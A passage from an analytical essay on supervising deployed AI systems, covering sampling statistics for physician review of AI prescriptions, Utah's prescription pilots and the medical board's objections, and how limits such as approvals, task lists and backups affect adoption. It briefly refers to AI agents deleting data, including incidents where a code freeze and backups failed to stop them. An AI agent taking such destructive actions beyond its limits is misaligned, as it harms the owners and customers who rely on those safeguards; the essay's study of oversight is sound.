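The percentages use 95% confidence and assume that the physician notices every error and that later patients resemble earlier ones. It makes sense to loosen the review gradually because a hundred correct prescriptions are good evidence against frequent mistakes but weak evidence against rare ones. A system that makes a dangerous mistake with one in 1,000 patients on average would still have a 61% chance of making none with the first 500.

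A physician who approves prescriptions beforehand can stop a bad one before the patient gets it. A physician who reviews them afterwards can still contact the patient, and a mistake with a skin cream is usually easier to correct than one with heart medicine.

A weekly sample does little to protect individual patients. If the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week and the physician read 50, 95% of the errors would go unread. But the sample could reveal a sudden rise in errors. If an update raised the error rate from 0.5% to 5%, the chance of at least one error among the 50 would rise from 22% to 92%. It would then be sensible for the physician to go back to approving every prescription until someone had found the cause.

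The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) adds limits beyond the review. Nolla Health may offer only the services in its approved proposal and must keep its test systems separate from live ones where applicable. The company's terms of service may not exclude its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Utah made the company responsible for monitoring its own system, whereas New York put a warning on its chatbot and left users to check its output.

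Utah's earlier pilot deals with riskier drugs and has a longer review. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI system has renewed existing prescriptions for conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If the system made a dangerous mistake with one in 1,000 patients on average, there would be a 29% chance of no such mistakes among these 1,250 patients.

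These safeguards did not convince the state's medical licensing board, which strongly recommended in April that the renewal pilot be suspended (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*). Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The state defended the pilot, partly because the system has to pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician. The pilot was still running seven months after it started, with a list of 191 common drugs (Fierce Healthcare, *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*).

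The acne pilot is too new to show whether its stages work. Results from its first 500 patients would be more useful than most incident reports, because they would include the number of prescriptions as well as the number of errors.

### Whether limits reduce adoption

Limits can increase or reduce adoption, depending on what the organization would have done without them. Utah's permission covers only the services in the approved proposal, so the limits are a condition of any use. In the maintenance example, a firm without any of the three limits should give the agent none of the 1,000 tasks. With only the task list, it should give the agent 800, and with a backup, all 1,000. Anthropic's ban on live web access reduced adoption because it ended a use that would otherwise have continued.

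Approval requirements and narrow task lists are more likely to reduce adoption than backups are, because they take up people's time or keep work away from the agent. But they can increase adoption where managers, regulators or customers would otherwise reject the agent. The step limits in the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues studied may have this effect. Stopping an agent after ten steps restricts what it can do, but its owner may not have deployed it without that limit.

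More adoption can also mean more incidents, even when the limits work. The maintenance firm has no deletions if it refuses the agent. If it uses the agent with a backup, it has one deletion for every 1,000 tasks, at $10,000 each, but is $80,000 better off overall. Someone who counted incidents would conclude that the firm had become less safe, and would be right if customers bore most of the cost of each deletion.

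Some limits increase adoption without making it safer, because people trust them even though they don't work. Lemkin's code freeze and PocketOS's backups are examples. A firm can check for the same problem by copying its database, trying to delete the copy and its backup with the agent's login, and then trying to restore the data.
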